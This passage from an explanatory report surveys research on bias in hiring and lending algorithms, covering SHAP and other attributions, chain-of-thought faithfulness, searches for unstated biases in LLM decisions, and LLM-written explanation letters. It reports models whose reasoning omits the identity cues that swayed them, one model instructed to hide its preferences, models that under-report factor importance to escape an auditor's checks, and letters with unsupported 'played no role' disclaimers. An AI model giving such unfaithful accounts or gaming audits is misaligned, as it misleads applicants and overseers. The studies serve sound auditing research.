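A lay reader could easily draw a false conclusion from either. Every woman gets the penalty and no man does, yet "Gender: 0" looks like proof that the program treats women and men alike. A sentence written from that number, such as "your gender did not affect your score", would sound even more reassuring. "Gender: 0.25" suggests that the program uses gender and that deleting the gender field would at least reduce the problem, when deleting it would change nothing. Comparing average penalties would reveal the disparity without any explanation,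 since the average is 1 for women and 0 for men. A paired test that changed only the gender field would miss the disparity, as the interventional version does.

Researchers disagree about which version to use. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally, but suggested simplifying the calculation by treating features as independent, which produces the interventional version. Janzing and colleagues argue that this shortcut is better than the original definition, because a feature that the model ignores should get a value of zero. Critics object that the shortcut requires the model to score people who do not exist, such as men from women's colleges.

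In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) think the choice between the interventional and conditional versions should depend on the purpose. They trained a model on loan records to predict default, ranked each applicant's features with both versions, and then set up to ten of the top features to their average values, one at a time. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk far more, so it is the better guide for an applicant who wants a different decision from the same model. In a separate model of mortality, they left out body mass index, and the conditional version still assigned it importance because it was correlated with waist size and other inputs. Chen and colleagues suggest that this could reveal when a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers excluded, although they add that a simple check of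 correlations could do so too. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy.

### Disagreement and built-in preferences

Different attribution methods often highlight different words in the same text, even when explaining the same model. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested the methods themselves for bias. They generated sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks, labelled the sequences at random and trained two language models, BERT and ModernBERT, to predict the labels. Random labels cannot be predicted, and the models did about as well as chance. Since no position carried information, an unbiased method should have picked each position as the most important about equally often.

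Vanilla Gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in each word's numerical representation, had the most unusual position preferences in five of six comparisons. When it explained ModernBERT's predictions for strings of full stops and commas, it heavily favoured the start of the sequence. It scored 0.66 on a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1 (maximum preference), while LIME scored 0.07. Integrated Gradients, a related method that adds up such responses along a path from a neutral input, was more even across positions but favoured full stops over commas.

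This could matter for a CV, which usually begins with a name. A method that favours early words might highlight "Lakisha" even if the model ignored names, and a method that favours later words might overlook a name that the model used. But Kamp and colleagues did not test CVs, and the preferences for word position were milder when the models had something to learn. In a second experiment, the models learned to recognise statements about causes almost perfectly, and explanations of BERT favoured the last of three sentences only slightly.

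In the random-label experiment, two common measures of faithfulness, which remove words and record how the model's confidence changes, were near zero for most methods and did not single out Vanilla Gradient. Comparing methods was more useful, because the method that differed most from the others was usually the most biased. This is a reason to distrust an outlier, but agreement among methods does not prove that they are right. They may share a bias, or the question may not be answerable with any of them.

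### What an attribution cannot settle

An accurate attribution may not show how a model would respond to a change in its input. Suppose two programs score applicants only on years of experience. Both give an applicant with eight years a score of 60, and both have an average score of 50, so the SHAP value for experience is +10 in each. A ninth year would raise the applicant's score in one program but lower it in the other, which treats someone with nine years as overqualified. An applicant who sees only the +10 cannot tell which program is in use.

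In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that the problem is general. Their main theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, such as the average output. It is linear in this sense if, when a model adds up separate effects, each feature's attribution depends only on its own effect. The theorem also requires a model flexible enough for its output to bend in different directions at different inputs, as most neural networks are.

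Suppose someone uses such an attribution to decide whether a model responds to a feature near a particular input. Sensitivity is the chance of correctly saying that it does, and specificity is the chance of correctly saying that it does not, each taken for the worst-case model. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin would have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5 each, which is the best the theorem allows. The proof works by changing the model far from the applicant, which moves the baseline, and so the attribution, to any value without changing how the model treats similar applicants. So a positive attribution does not mean that increasing the feature would raise the output, and an attribution of zero does not mean that the feature has no effect.

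This worst-case result does not mean that every SHAP value is uninformative. For linear models, such as the invented program that penalises gaps, most attribution methods recover the model's behaviour correctly. The proof also assumes that the feature can take a range of values, so it applies naturally to a proxy such as years out of work, but not directly to a yes-or-no gender field.

Experiments suggest that the problem is also common in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the model was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that concentrate on nearby inputs, including LIME, sometimes did much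 better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. There was also no way to know in advance which method would work for a given task.

Their remedy is to query the model directly, changing a feature and checking whether the output changes. This can take many queries. In one of their examples, with ten features and a limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 are enough to detect a small effect more than 90 percent of the time with no false alarms. A gender field with two values is far easier to test. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, a single swap shows whether the field matters for that applicant.

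### Explanations that work better for one gender

The quality of an explanation can also depend on whom it is about. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) applied six attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, to five language models and scored each explanation on faithfulness, simplicity and stability. Much of the data consisted of sentence pairs such as "She is cynically false about her childhood" and the same sentence about a man. One test of faithfulness deletes the words that the explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's confidence falls. If confidence barely falls, the explanation has probably missed the words the model relied on.

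The scores differed significantly between male and female inputs in 3,647 of 5,040 combinations of data, model, method, measure and training run, or 72.4 percent. Chance alone would produce about 250. In 54.8 percent of the combinations the gap was also at least 0.2 standard deviations, which Dhaini and colleagues call considerable, though statisticians usually regard 0.2 as small. The gaps varied with the model and the measure of quality, and did not consistently favour men or women.

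Dhaini and colleagues also trained two models from scratch on only the balanced sentence pairs, and more than 80 percent of those runs still showed a significant gap, so biased training data was not the only cause. But the task in those pairs was to identify the gender in the sentence, so gender was bound to matter. Gaps were less common in a text version of the COMPAS records, where gender influenced the prediction less. All five models were small by current standards, and the largest had about 355 million weights.

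Even so, the finding creates a problem for anyone who uses explanations to catch mistakes. Dhaini and colleagues imagine a system that misdiagnoses a man and a woman who have identical symptoms. The explanation of the woman's diagnosis reveals the error, while the explanation of the man's highlights plausible symptoms and leads the doctor to accept it. Similarly, a program that assesses job applications might make as many mistakes about men as about women, yet a recruiter who relied on its explanations could correct more of the mistakes about one group.

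### Attributions as automatic bias detectors

The best evidence for attributions comes from software that detects hate speech, which may wrongly flag a comment as toxic because it mentions a religion or race. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested whether attributions could find these cases automatically. For each comment, they replaced the identity words with words for other groups and measured how much the model's confidence in its classification changed. They checked whether the change was larger when an attribution method gave the original identity words more importance.

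The best methods worked fairly well. One, occlusion, deletes a word and records the change in the output. Another measures the overall size of the model's response to tiny changes in a word, ignoring its direction. Wang and colleagues used this second method to sort 4,000 comments about race that the model Qwen3-4B had classified. After a swap, the model's output shifted by an average of 5.02 percentage points for the half with the highest importance scores for identity words, and by only 0.09 points for the other half. However, the correlation between being in the top half and the size of the shift was just 0.19, so a high score is better used as a reason to test a comment than as a measure of bias. A version of the second method that averaged the responses, and so depended on their direction, did considerably worse.

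Attributions were less reliable for choosing the fairest of several models. Swapping identity words in a few hundred comments predicted a model's later bias more consistently than any attribution method, and usually took less computing. The swap test had an advantage because the later bias was also measured by swapping words, but an auditor would want to know about that kind of bias. Wang and colleagues suggest that attributions from different models are hard to compare because methods for reducing bias also change the attributions.

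Both approaches started from a list of identity words, such as terms for Black and white people. They would miss a model's penalty for African American English in a comment that contained none of the listed words. Attributions also offer little protection against a dishonest developer, who can make a model produce harmless-looking explanations while its decisions remain biased.

Defenders of attributions reply that these objections apply mainly to a person with a single explanation. Developers can compute thousands, look for patterns and test their suspicions. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a program classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism with 94 percent accuracy. LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism.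 Anyone who saw this would know that the accuracy figure was misleading and that the headers should be removed.

Attributions can help with identity-based bias by suggesting cues that nobody had thought to test. If "women's" repeatedly gets a negative weight, a developer can remove it from several hundred CVs and count how many decisions change. Wang and colleagues also used attributions during training to discourage reliance on identity words, which reduced several gaps between groups with little loss of accuracy. Their human study suggests that attribution scores can also help people audit a model for fairness.

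The reply is convincing for developers, who can check an attribution before acting on it. It is little help to a rejected applicant, who has one explanation and no access to the model. It may also apply less well to newer language models, many of which write out their reasoning before they answer. Wang and colleagues excluded such models because the attributions mostly pointed to the model's own reasoning steps instead of the words in the comment.

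## Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain a decision in ordinary sentences, which an applicant can read without knowing what a SHAP value is. In some systems, the model makes the decision and gives its reasons. In others, a separate program makes the decision, software computes feature attributions, and a language model turns them into a letter to the applicant. Anyone who has the attributions can check the letter against them. When a model explains its own decision, there are no attributions to check against, so researchers test the explanation by changing the input and seeing whether the decision changes.

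### Reasons that leave out identity

Many language models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. It often improves the answer, but it may not be an accurate record of how the model got there, even though it looks like one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues arranged the multiple-choice questions in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

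Turpin and colleagues also found that social stereotypes could sway a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this omission with two candidates for a nursing job: a highly intelligent and compassionate 54-year-old man, and a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. Over 100 trials, GPT-3.5 favoured the woman by 74 percent to 26. With only the genders swapped, it favoured the 54-year-old, now a woman, by 70 percent to 30. One explanation of the first choice cited the younger candidate's problem-solving, one explanation of the second cited the older candidate's experience, and none of the explanations gave gender as a reason.

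The example comes from *Walk the Talk?* (2025), which found the same omission in GPT-4o and a Claude model. In one question about two people, GPT-4o's explanations never mentioned their genders or social identities, though each had an effect of at least 0.51 on its answers, on the study's scale. The explanations always mentioned what the two people had done, which had an effect of no more than 0.19.

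Luo and colleagues call an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that did not.

### Searching for unstated biases

Those tests started from a bias that a researcher already suspected. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that proposes possible biases itself and looks for unverbalized ones. A bias is unverbalized, by the paper's definition, if it meets two conditions. First, the factor being tested must change the model's decisions, meaning that in paired tests significantly more decisions flip one way than the other by McNemar's test. Second, the model must cite the factor as a reason in no more than 30 percent of the pairs that flipped. In the earlier invented test, where 90 pairs flipped, the bias would be unverbalized if the model cited identity in 27 or fewer.

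An explanation that says religion is "not a factor" counts as citing religion, but one that only repeats that the applicant is Hindu does not, because it is restating the application.

The search begins with 30 applications, three from each of ten groups of similar applications. A language model reads them and proposes factors that might sway a biased person, without seeing any of the tested model's decisions. A second model writes two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without it or with its opposite. A third model checks that the two versions don't differ in any other important way. This check removed 235 of the 556 proposed factors. One of the removed factors was the prestige of the applicant's college, because many of the rewritten résumés also changed the level of the degree, for example from a Harvard bachelor's degree to a community college associate degree.

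The program next drops any factor that the tested model cites in more than 30 percent of its decisions on the original applications. It submits about 200 pairs for each remaining factor, drops the factors that the model now cites too often, and keeps doubling the sample. It stops early when an effect is clear or has almost no chance of becoming significant. It also corrects for the number of factors it tests.

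To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed one of the models to favour certain loan applicants and hide the preference. The program detected 34 of 40 hidden preferences. When they told the model to state its preferences openly, the program correctly flagged none of the 40 as hidden.

### What the search found

The seven tested models all date from 2025: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and two sizes of Gemma 3. They decided whether to interview job applicants (1,336 résumés), approve loans (2,500 synthetic applications) and admit students to university (1,500 synthetic applications). The program found 52 unverbalized biases, with an average effect of 3.4 percentage points. These were the main ones:

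| Decision | Favoured applicants | Models affected | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Women | 5 of 7 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Interview | Black applicants | 5 of 7 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Loan | Women | 5 of 7 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Loan | Ethnic minorities | 2 of 7 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Loan | Writers of good English | 3 of 7 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Admission | Women | 3 of 7 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| Admission | Ethnic minorities | 4 of 7 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

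Every gender effect favoured women and every racial effect favoured a minority, as in most of the hiring audits. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but they did not test models before and after training. Wang and colleagues made that comparison and found that the advantages for women and Black candidates grew with alignment training, which partly fits the suggestion.

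The margins of error are wide, and for a third of the 52 biases they include zero. This is a smaller problem than it sounds, because the formula behind them is normally used for independent samples and doesn't account for the pairing that makes McNemar's test sensitive.

QwQ-32B also favoured résumés that mentioned fluent Spanish, by 4 points, although the job advertisement did not ask for it. In a small follow-up with four other models, adding Spanish raised acceptance more than adding French or German did. This may reflect an ethnic association rather than a general preference for language skills, but none of the follow-up effects remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

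In one pair of loan applications, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version and approved the other. Neither response cited religion as a reason. Both discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, which the rejection described as an insurmountable concern and the approval described as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness.

Another pair of applications described a janitor with an income of $156,564. Claude rejected the version that listed him as Caucasian, describing the income as implausible for a janitor and raising "potential fraud or misrepresentation". It approved the loan in the version that listed him as African American, describing the same figure as a "strong income level".

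Across all 2,500 loan applications, Claude approved the version with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision changed between versions. That figure could understate how often Claude cited religion when religion mattered. The models' settings allowed some randomness, and each version got only one answer, so some decisions would have changed even between identical applications. The reported effect and p-value imply that the decision changed in about 350 pairs, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. Chance cannot plausibly explain that imbalance, but religion need only account for about 90 of the changes. In many of the others, Claude may have been accurate in leaving religion out of its reasons.

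### How often the models did cite the factor

For the six models other than Grok, the program considered 1,926 combinations of a model and a factor and found 49 unverbalized biases. It dropped 1,554 combinations (81 percent) because the model cited the factor too often, and another 323 showed no significant effect. The 81 percent is not a count of openly admitted biases, because many of the cited factors were ordinary qualifications, such as seniority, and the program dropped more than half of the cited factors before measuring any effect.

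Models openly mentioned some of the factors with the largest effects. Living near the job raised a candidate's acceptance rate by 20 points and signs of willingness to learn raised it by 18, and the models mentioned these factors in their reasoning every time they changed a decision. Whether a model mentions a factor can also depend on the task. In a hiring test, good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points and was mentioned in the reasoning in 79 percent of responses. In loan decisions, three models favoured good English but seldom gave it as a reason.

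Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned identity. For one racial factor in university admissions, it cited race in 67.5 percent of its decisions on the original applications, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. It wrote that one applicant's likely minority background "adds diversity value". Because the program dropped this factor before testing it, the study does not show how much race changed Grok's decisions.

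Under the rule for what counts as citing, the software that detects citations can also count a denial as a citation. In loan decisions, for example, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's demographics and called them "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The search could therefore miss a model that regularly denied using race while race changed its decisions. The software also makes mistakes. It agreed with human readers on 84 of 100 responses, and it more often marked a citation where they found none than missed one they found.

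### Newer reasoning models

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering, which might make their explanations more complete. Tests with planted hints offer some support for this. Arcuschin and colleagues cite work by Chua and Evans in which reasoning models acknowledged the influence of cues, such as a professor's supposed opinion, 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for other models. In another test that Barez and colleagues describe, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted answer about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. Newer models do not necessarily acknowledge hints more often. Luo and colleagues found rates of 23 percent for Qwen3.5-9B and 12 percent for Gemma 4 12B, both small models.

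A planted hint is easier to recognise and name than the effect of an applicant's gender, so Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with a standard model built from the same base. In loan decisions, each model had three biases that its explanations did not mention. Both favoured minority applicants, but only the reasoning model favoured women and only the standard model favoured formal writing. The researchers also report that each model cited about 97 percent of the factors that significantly affected its decisions. This figure is doubtful because for QwQ it includes 25 factors that the researchers elsewhere list as not significant. Three biases per model are also too few to show that reasoning training makes no difference.

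Better evidence on recent models comes from *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models with downloadable weights, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The prompts asked about contested matters, such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and included information about the user's own leanings. Some prompts summarized the user's views, while others contained only raw material such as emails or browsing history. When answers followed the user's leanings, all 15 models mentioned the tailoring in their reasoning less often if they had to infer those leanings from raw material than if they were given a summary. They also mentioned it less often when the information came from a software tool instead of the user's message.

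Both conditions are common in hiring. A CV usually signals identity through a name or an activity, and a hiring agent may use a tool to fetch CVs from a database. But Gema and colleagues tested users' preferences rather than applicants' identities, so the pattern may not hold in hiring.

The biases may also have changed. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) found no significant effect of demographic cues on the hiring scores or ranks that two recent OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave to CVs. It cautions that this does not prove that the models are unbiased. Rerunning a model on the same CVs changed the shortlist about as much as changing the demographic cues did, and somewhat more for GPT-6.1 Sol, so random variation could hide a small bias. The effect sizes that Arcuschin and colleagues measured are for models from 2025 and may not hold for current ones.

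### What a missing or stated reason shows

A person who reads only a model's reasoning will miss a bias if the reasoning omits the factor that changes its decisions. Such an omission does not show that the model is concealing anything. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. An analysis of its internal calculations found that it combined a rough estimate, something near 36 plus something near 60, with other addition features. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying. This description was wrong, but the model may have given the usual account of addition because it had no access to its own method.

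The omitted factor can also influence the answer through the stated reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) found that a hint can affect the answer partly through reasoning that never mentions it. In the loan example, religion may have changed how Claude described the debt ratio, and that description may have led to the verdict. The stated reasoning would then be a real cause of the decision, though an incomplete account of it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes similar cases, in which the reasoning gives no false cause but a reader still could not use it to predict what the model would do.

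Explanations unavoidably leave some things out. Barez and colleagues do not expect reasoning text to report every calculation, only the important causes and how they relate to one another. By that standard, omitting religion is a serious fault if religion changed the decision, but not a fault if it had no effect.

The reason a model gives for a decision may not be what caused it. Claude cited the janitor's income as grounds for suspicion in one version and as a strength in the other, so the income alone cannot explain the rejection.

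An auditor who tests only the stated reasons gives the model an incentive to state fewer, as *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows. Suppose a model reports a number p between 0 and 1 for how much each factor mattered. The auditor checks some factors by changing them several times, records the share D of changes that alter the answer, and deducts (p − D)² points. Because D comes from only a few trials, even an honest report usually loses points when checked. If the auditor checks factors in proportion to their reported importance, a model that reports zero for everything faces no checks and loses no points. When Zhang and colleagues told five commercial models the payoffs, the models almost always chose to under-report under this rule and to report truthfully when the checks did not depend on the report. An auditor should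 therefore reserve some checks for factors the model reports as unimportant.

Luo and colleagues propose changing the decision to fit the explanation. Their software deletes everything in the input that the explanation did not cite as a reason, then asks the model again. In the nursing example, it would delete gender. For Qwen3.5-9B, in tests with planted hints, this raised the correlation between how much a factor affected the answer and how often the explanation cited it from 0.27 to 0.87. The method cannot remove a cue that the explanation cites as a reason. If a model cites the women's chess club as evidence of strategic thinking, the club stays in the CV and still signals gender.

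### Letters built from feature attributions

Identity can affect an explanation even when the language model had no part in the decision. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) stated the outcome in each prompt and asked models only to explain it. Changing just the person's name produced systematic differences in the explanations.

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, studied letters that language models wrote to explain predictions. They trained prediction programs on data without protected attributes about German loan applicants, Saudi employees, Portuguese school pupils and American law students. From each dataset they took 100 people with an unfavourable prediction. Five language models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini, Mistral Large and Ministral 14B) received each person's profile and the three features with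 the largest SHAP values, and wrote an explanation of up to 250 words. One letter told a loan applicant that the 48-month term they wanted was much longer than the 18-month average among approved applicants, that a low bank balance had also counted against them, and that their credit history had helped slightly.

Each model wrote explanations under three conditions, in which the profile disclosed the person's protected attributes, withheld them, or disclosed them with one swapped, for example by relabelling a white applicant as Black. The prompt stated that the prediction program had not used these attributes.

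The letters rarely mentioned the attributes disclosed in the profile. The average letter mentioned between 1.1 percent (GPT-4o mini) and 6.8 percent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of them. Outside the school data, 45 of 46 mentions were disclaimers that the program had not used the attribute.

Among people whom the program would have rejected for law school, Claude included a disclaimer in its letters to 19 of 50 non-white applicants (38 percent) and 6 of 50 white applicants (12 percent). When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, their rate fell to 10 percent, so the racial label caused the difference.

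The disclaimers also took up space. Claude's law school letters with a disclaimer mentioned 10.7 percent of the features outside the top three, against 23.6 percent for letters without one. For the same non-white applicants, the average fell from 28.0 percent when the profile withheld race and gender to 14.7 percent when it disclosed them. The law data contain only three such features, so this drop is about 0.4 of a feature per letter. Van den Bulck and colleagues found no significant difference between white and non-white applicants in how many of these features their letters mentioned.

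A typical disclaimer said that "your gender and race played no role in this decision". The evidence doesn't fully support this, because the program could still have penalised people through a proxy for gender or race.

In the school data, GPT-4o mini made the opposite mistake of citing a factor that had not affected the decision. It mentioned health in 27.9 percent of letters to pupils in poor health and 1.8 percent of letters to the others. In nearly half of these cases, it told the pupil that health had affected the outcome, even though the prompt said the program had not used it.

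Other errors had nothing to do with the identity label but still affected some groups more. In the Saudi data, having one to five years of experience always counted in an employee's favour. GPT-4o mini presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases, because that sounds more plausible. More women than men had one to five years of experience, so the model gave the correct direction of the most important feature's effect in only 37 percent of letters to women, against 70 percent of letters to men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 made far fewer such errors and showed no significant group differences in accuracy.

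GPT-4.1's letters to boys in the school data were less positive in tone than its letters to girls, scoring 0.37 against 0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1. Relabelling the girls as boys lowered the score of their letters to 0.36, although the letters did not mention sex.

Withholding protected attributes removed most of the differences that came from the labels, including the disclaimers and the difference in tone. It did not fix the factual errors and sometimes added to them. In letters to Saudi women, GPT-4o mini stated 95.6 percent of feature values correctly when it received their protected attributes, but only 84.2 percent when it did not. Only the letters that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 wrote without the protected attributes showed no significant differences between groups. With 100 people per dataset and one letter per person in each condition, the study could have missed smaller differences.

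## How to measure whether users notice bias, and what was found

People may know that AI can be biased without recognising a biased output. In *AI, Bias, and Inclusion*, Talukdar and Salmani (2026) surveyed 100 students at a Canadian university, and 89 percent agreed that AI can be biased. Only 41 percent said they had come across such bias, and 37 percent were unsure. The survey cannot show how many of the 41 percent were right, because there is no record of the outputs they had in mind. To measure whether people notice bias, researchers have to choose the outputs themselves, then show a biased version to some people and an unbiased version to others.

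### Designing the experiment

The wording of the question can change the answer. Participants who are asked "Was this ranking biased against women?" learn that gender is the point of the study, and some will only then think back over the names. Others will say yes because it seems the decent answer. It is better to start with an open question, such as "What did you think of this ranking?", and to ask about bias only once participants can no longer change their first answer. Answers to the open question are closer to what a recruiter would notice at work, but they miss people who saw the pattern and did not think it worth mentioning, so the direct question is still useful afterwards.

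The control group should see the same applicants, layout and questions, with only the bias removed. Its answers show how often people report bias when there is none.

Participants also need to see enough outputs to notice a pattern. A list of twenty applicants is too short to reveal biases as small as those in the recent hiring audits, so experimenters use larger, more consistent biases. Participants who miss these are unlikely to notice subtler biases at work, but even those who notice them might miss the subtler ones.

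Another solution is to show users a summary of many outputs. In *GLEaN*, Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) blended the faces that an image generator produced for each prompt, such as "a doctor" or "a felon", into one portrait. They showed 291 Americans either the portraits or a data table, and both groups detected substantial gender and skin-tone bias. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard of fairness scores for a program that suggests job vacancies. Most correctly identified the most disadvantaged group, although their median score on a test of how the dashboard worked was only 43 percent. Reading a summary is easier than noticing bias in ordinary use, because someone else has already compared the outputs.

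Users can connect low scores with a group only if they can tell who belongs to it. This is easier in an experiment that shows names and photographs than for a recruiter reading anonymised CVs, where a program may still respond to hobbies or languages that hint at group membership. As in paired tests, researchers also need to check that people interpret cues such as names as intended.

### Hits and false alarms

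The share of people who report bias after seeing a biased ranking means little unless the researcher also knows how many report it after seeing an unbiased one. If 60 percent of the first group and 55 percent of the second report bias, most of the reports reflect general suspicion. If only 5 percent of the second group do, most of the first group's reports reflect the ranking itself.

Psychologists call the first number the hit rate, H, and the second the false-alarm rate, FA. In signal-detection theory, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies to language models, an observer reports a signal whenever the evidence passes some threshold. Sensitivity measures how well the reports separate biased from unbiased outputs:

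d′ = z(H) − z(FA).

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. If people report bias equally often in both groups, d′ is 0. In the example, d′ is 0.13 when the false alarm rate is 55 percent and 1.90 when it is 5 percent.

The threshold, or criterion, has its own formula:

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)].

A positive c means people are reluctant to report bias, and a negative c means they report it readily. Anything that makes everyone more suspicious will raise both the hit rate and the false alarm rate, so c falls, while d′ may not change.

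A simpler calculation assumes that a share p of people truly notice the bias and the rest report it as often as the control group does. Then H = p + (1 − p)FA, which gives

p = (H − FA)/(1 − FA).

For the two invented cases, p is 11 percent and 58 percent. This version is easier to explain, but it treats noticing as all or nothing, whereas d′ allows for vague impressions. If each person answers only once, the same data could result whether a third of the group saw the bias clearly or everyone had a faint suspicion.

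Small samples can produce rates of exactly 0 or 1, for which z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) measured how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones. It used a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of reports and 1 to the number of people. With no false alarms among 20 people, the corrected rate is 0.5/21, or 2.4 percent. The study also excluded "not sure" answers from the calculation instead of counting them as yes or no.

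### A hiring algorithm that marked down Turkish applicants

*Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) reports one of the few experiments on whether people notice bias that had a proper control group. In it, 260 German-speaking adults tried out what looked like a hiring algorithm. Each person filled two jobs, AI manager and software developer. For each job they saw eight male applicants, each with a photograph, name, age, degrees, previous jobs and a score out of 100. Two of the eight had names and photographs that suggested a Turkish background.

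Every applicant had a match with equal qualifications. In the unbiased version, the scores within a pair differed by no more than 2 points. In the biased version, each Turkish applicant scored about 10 points lower than his German match, and no Turkish applicant reached the final selection of two. Participants could change any score before they saw the final selection, but their changes did not affect it. They could then accept the selection or name a factor that deserved more weight.

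At the end, participants answered whether the algorithm had favoured German applicants and whether it had favoured Turkish ones:

| Version | People | Said it favoured Germans | Said it favoured Turkish applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 130 | 54 (41.5%) | 8 (6.2%) |
| Unbiased | 130 | 15 (11.5%) | 7 (5.4%) |

The hit rate is 41.5 percent and the false-alarm rate 11.5 percent, so

d′ = z(0.415) − z(0.115) = −0.214 + 1.198 ≈ 0.98.

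If the assumptions of signal-detection theory hold, people with this sensitivity who saw both versions side by side would pick out the biased one about 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. The criterion is 0.71, which means participants were reluctant to call the algorithm biased. After correcting for guessing, an estimated 34 percent of the people who used the biased algorithm noticed the bias, calculated as (0.415 − 0.115)/(1 − 0.115). The 30-point difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

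Even 34 percent may overstate how many people would notice the bias unprompted, because Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach did not ask an open question first. Comparison with the control group, which was asked the same question, accounts for guessing and for a wish to appear fair-minded, but not for people who worked out the pattern only after reading the question. On the other hand, the wording may have led to an undercount. The researchers suggest also asking whether the algorithm was biased against each group, since negative wording tends to produce stronger responses.

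Participants did react to the bias in other ways. Those with the biased algorithm changed the scores by 11.8 points on the study's measure, compared with 9.5 in the control group. Their changes narrowed the gap between Turkish applicants and matched German applicants by an average of about 6 points, compared with under 2 points in the control group, where there was almost no gap to narrow. Relative to the control group, editing removed perhaps 4 of the 10 points of bias.

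Yet people who changed the scores more were no more likely to report the bias. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach suggest that some participants corrected scores that looked wrong without realising that the errors fell on one group. That is plausible, but their measure of editing was crude. It added up changes to all eight applicants' scores in either direction, so someone who raised only the two Turkish applicants' scores would count as having changed little. Changes to the gap between Turkish and German applicants' scores might have better predicted who noticed the bias.

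Participants who were dissatisfied with the final selection were more likely to report the bias. In the manager round, 43 of the 83 dissatisfied people in the biased group reported it (52 percent), compared with 11 of the 47 satisfied people (23 percent). In the software developer round, the figures were 55 and 25 percent. Noticing the bias may have caused the dissatisfaction, or dissatisfied people may have looked harder for bias. Dissatisfaction alone would be a poor sign of bias, because participants were unhappy with half of the unbiased selections and 60 percent of the biased ones. Across both groups, their most common complaint was that the algorithm should give more weight to experience.

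Attitudes to Turkish people also predicted whether participants reported bias, but only on one of three measures. Participants who agreed more with statements such as "Turkish People should not push themselves where they are not wanted" were less likely to report bias, though this measure explained only 5 percent of the variation in reporting. The analysis covered all 260 participants, including the half who saw the unbiased algorithm, for whom "no" was the correct answer. Prejudiced participants may therefore have been worse at seeing the bias, or less willing to say that any algorithm favours Germans. Comparing how often people with different attitudes reported bias in the biased and unbiased algorithms would help to distinguish these explanations.

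Participants who missed the bias rated the algorithm's fairness at 3.80 on a five-point scale, slightly higher than the 3.67 that the control group gave the unbiased version. Those who noticed the bias gave it 2.44. Participants rated the algorithm only after using it, so part of this difference may be because trusting people are less likely to look for faults.

Most participants had never been involved in hiring. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach expect professional recruiters to behave similarly, because discrimination persists among them too, but did not test any.

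### Training pictures in which race matched emotion

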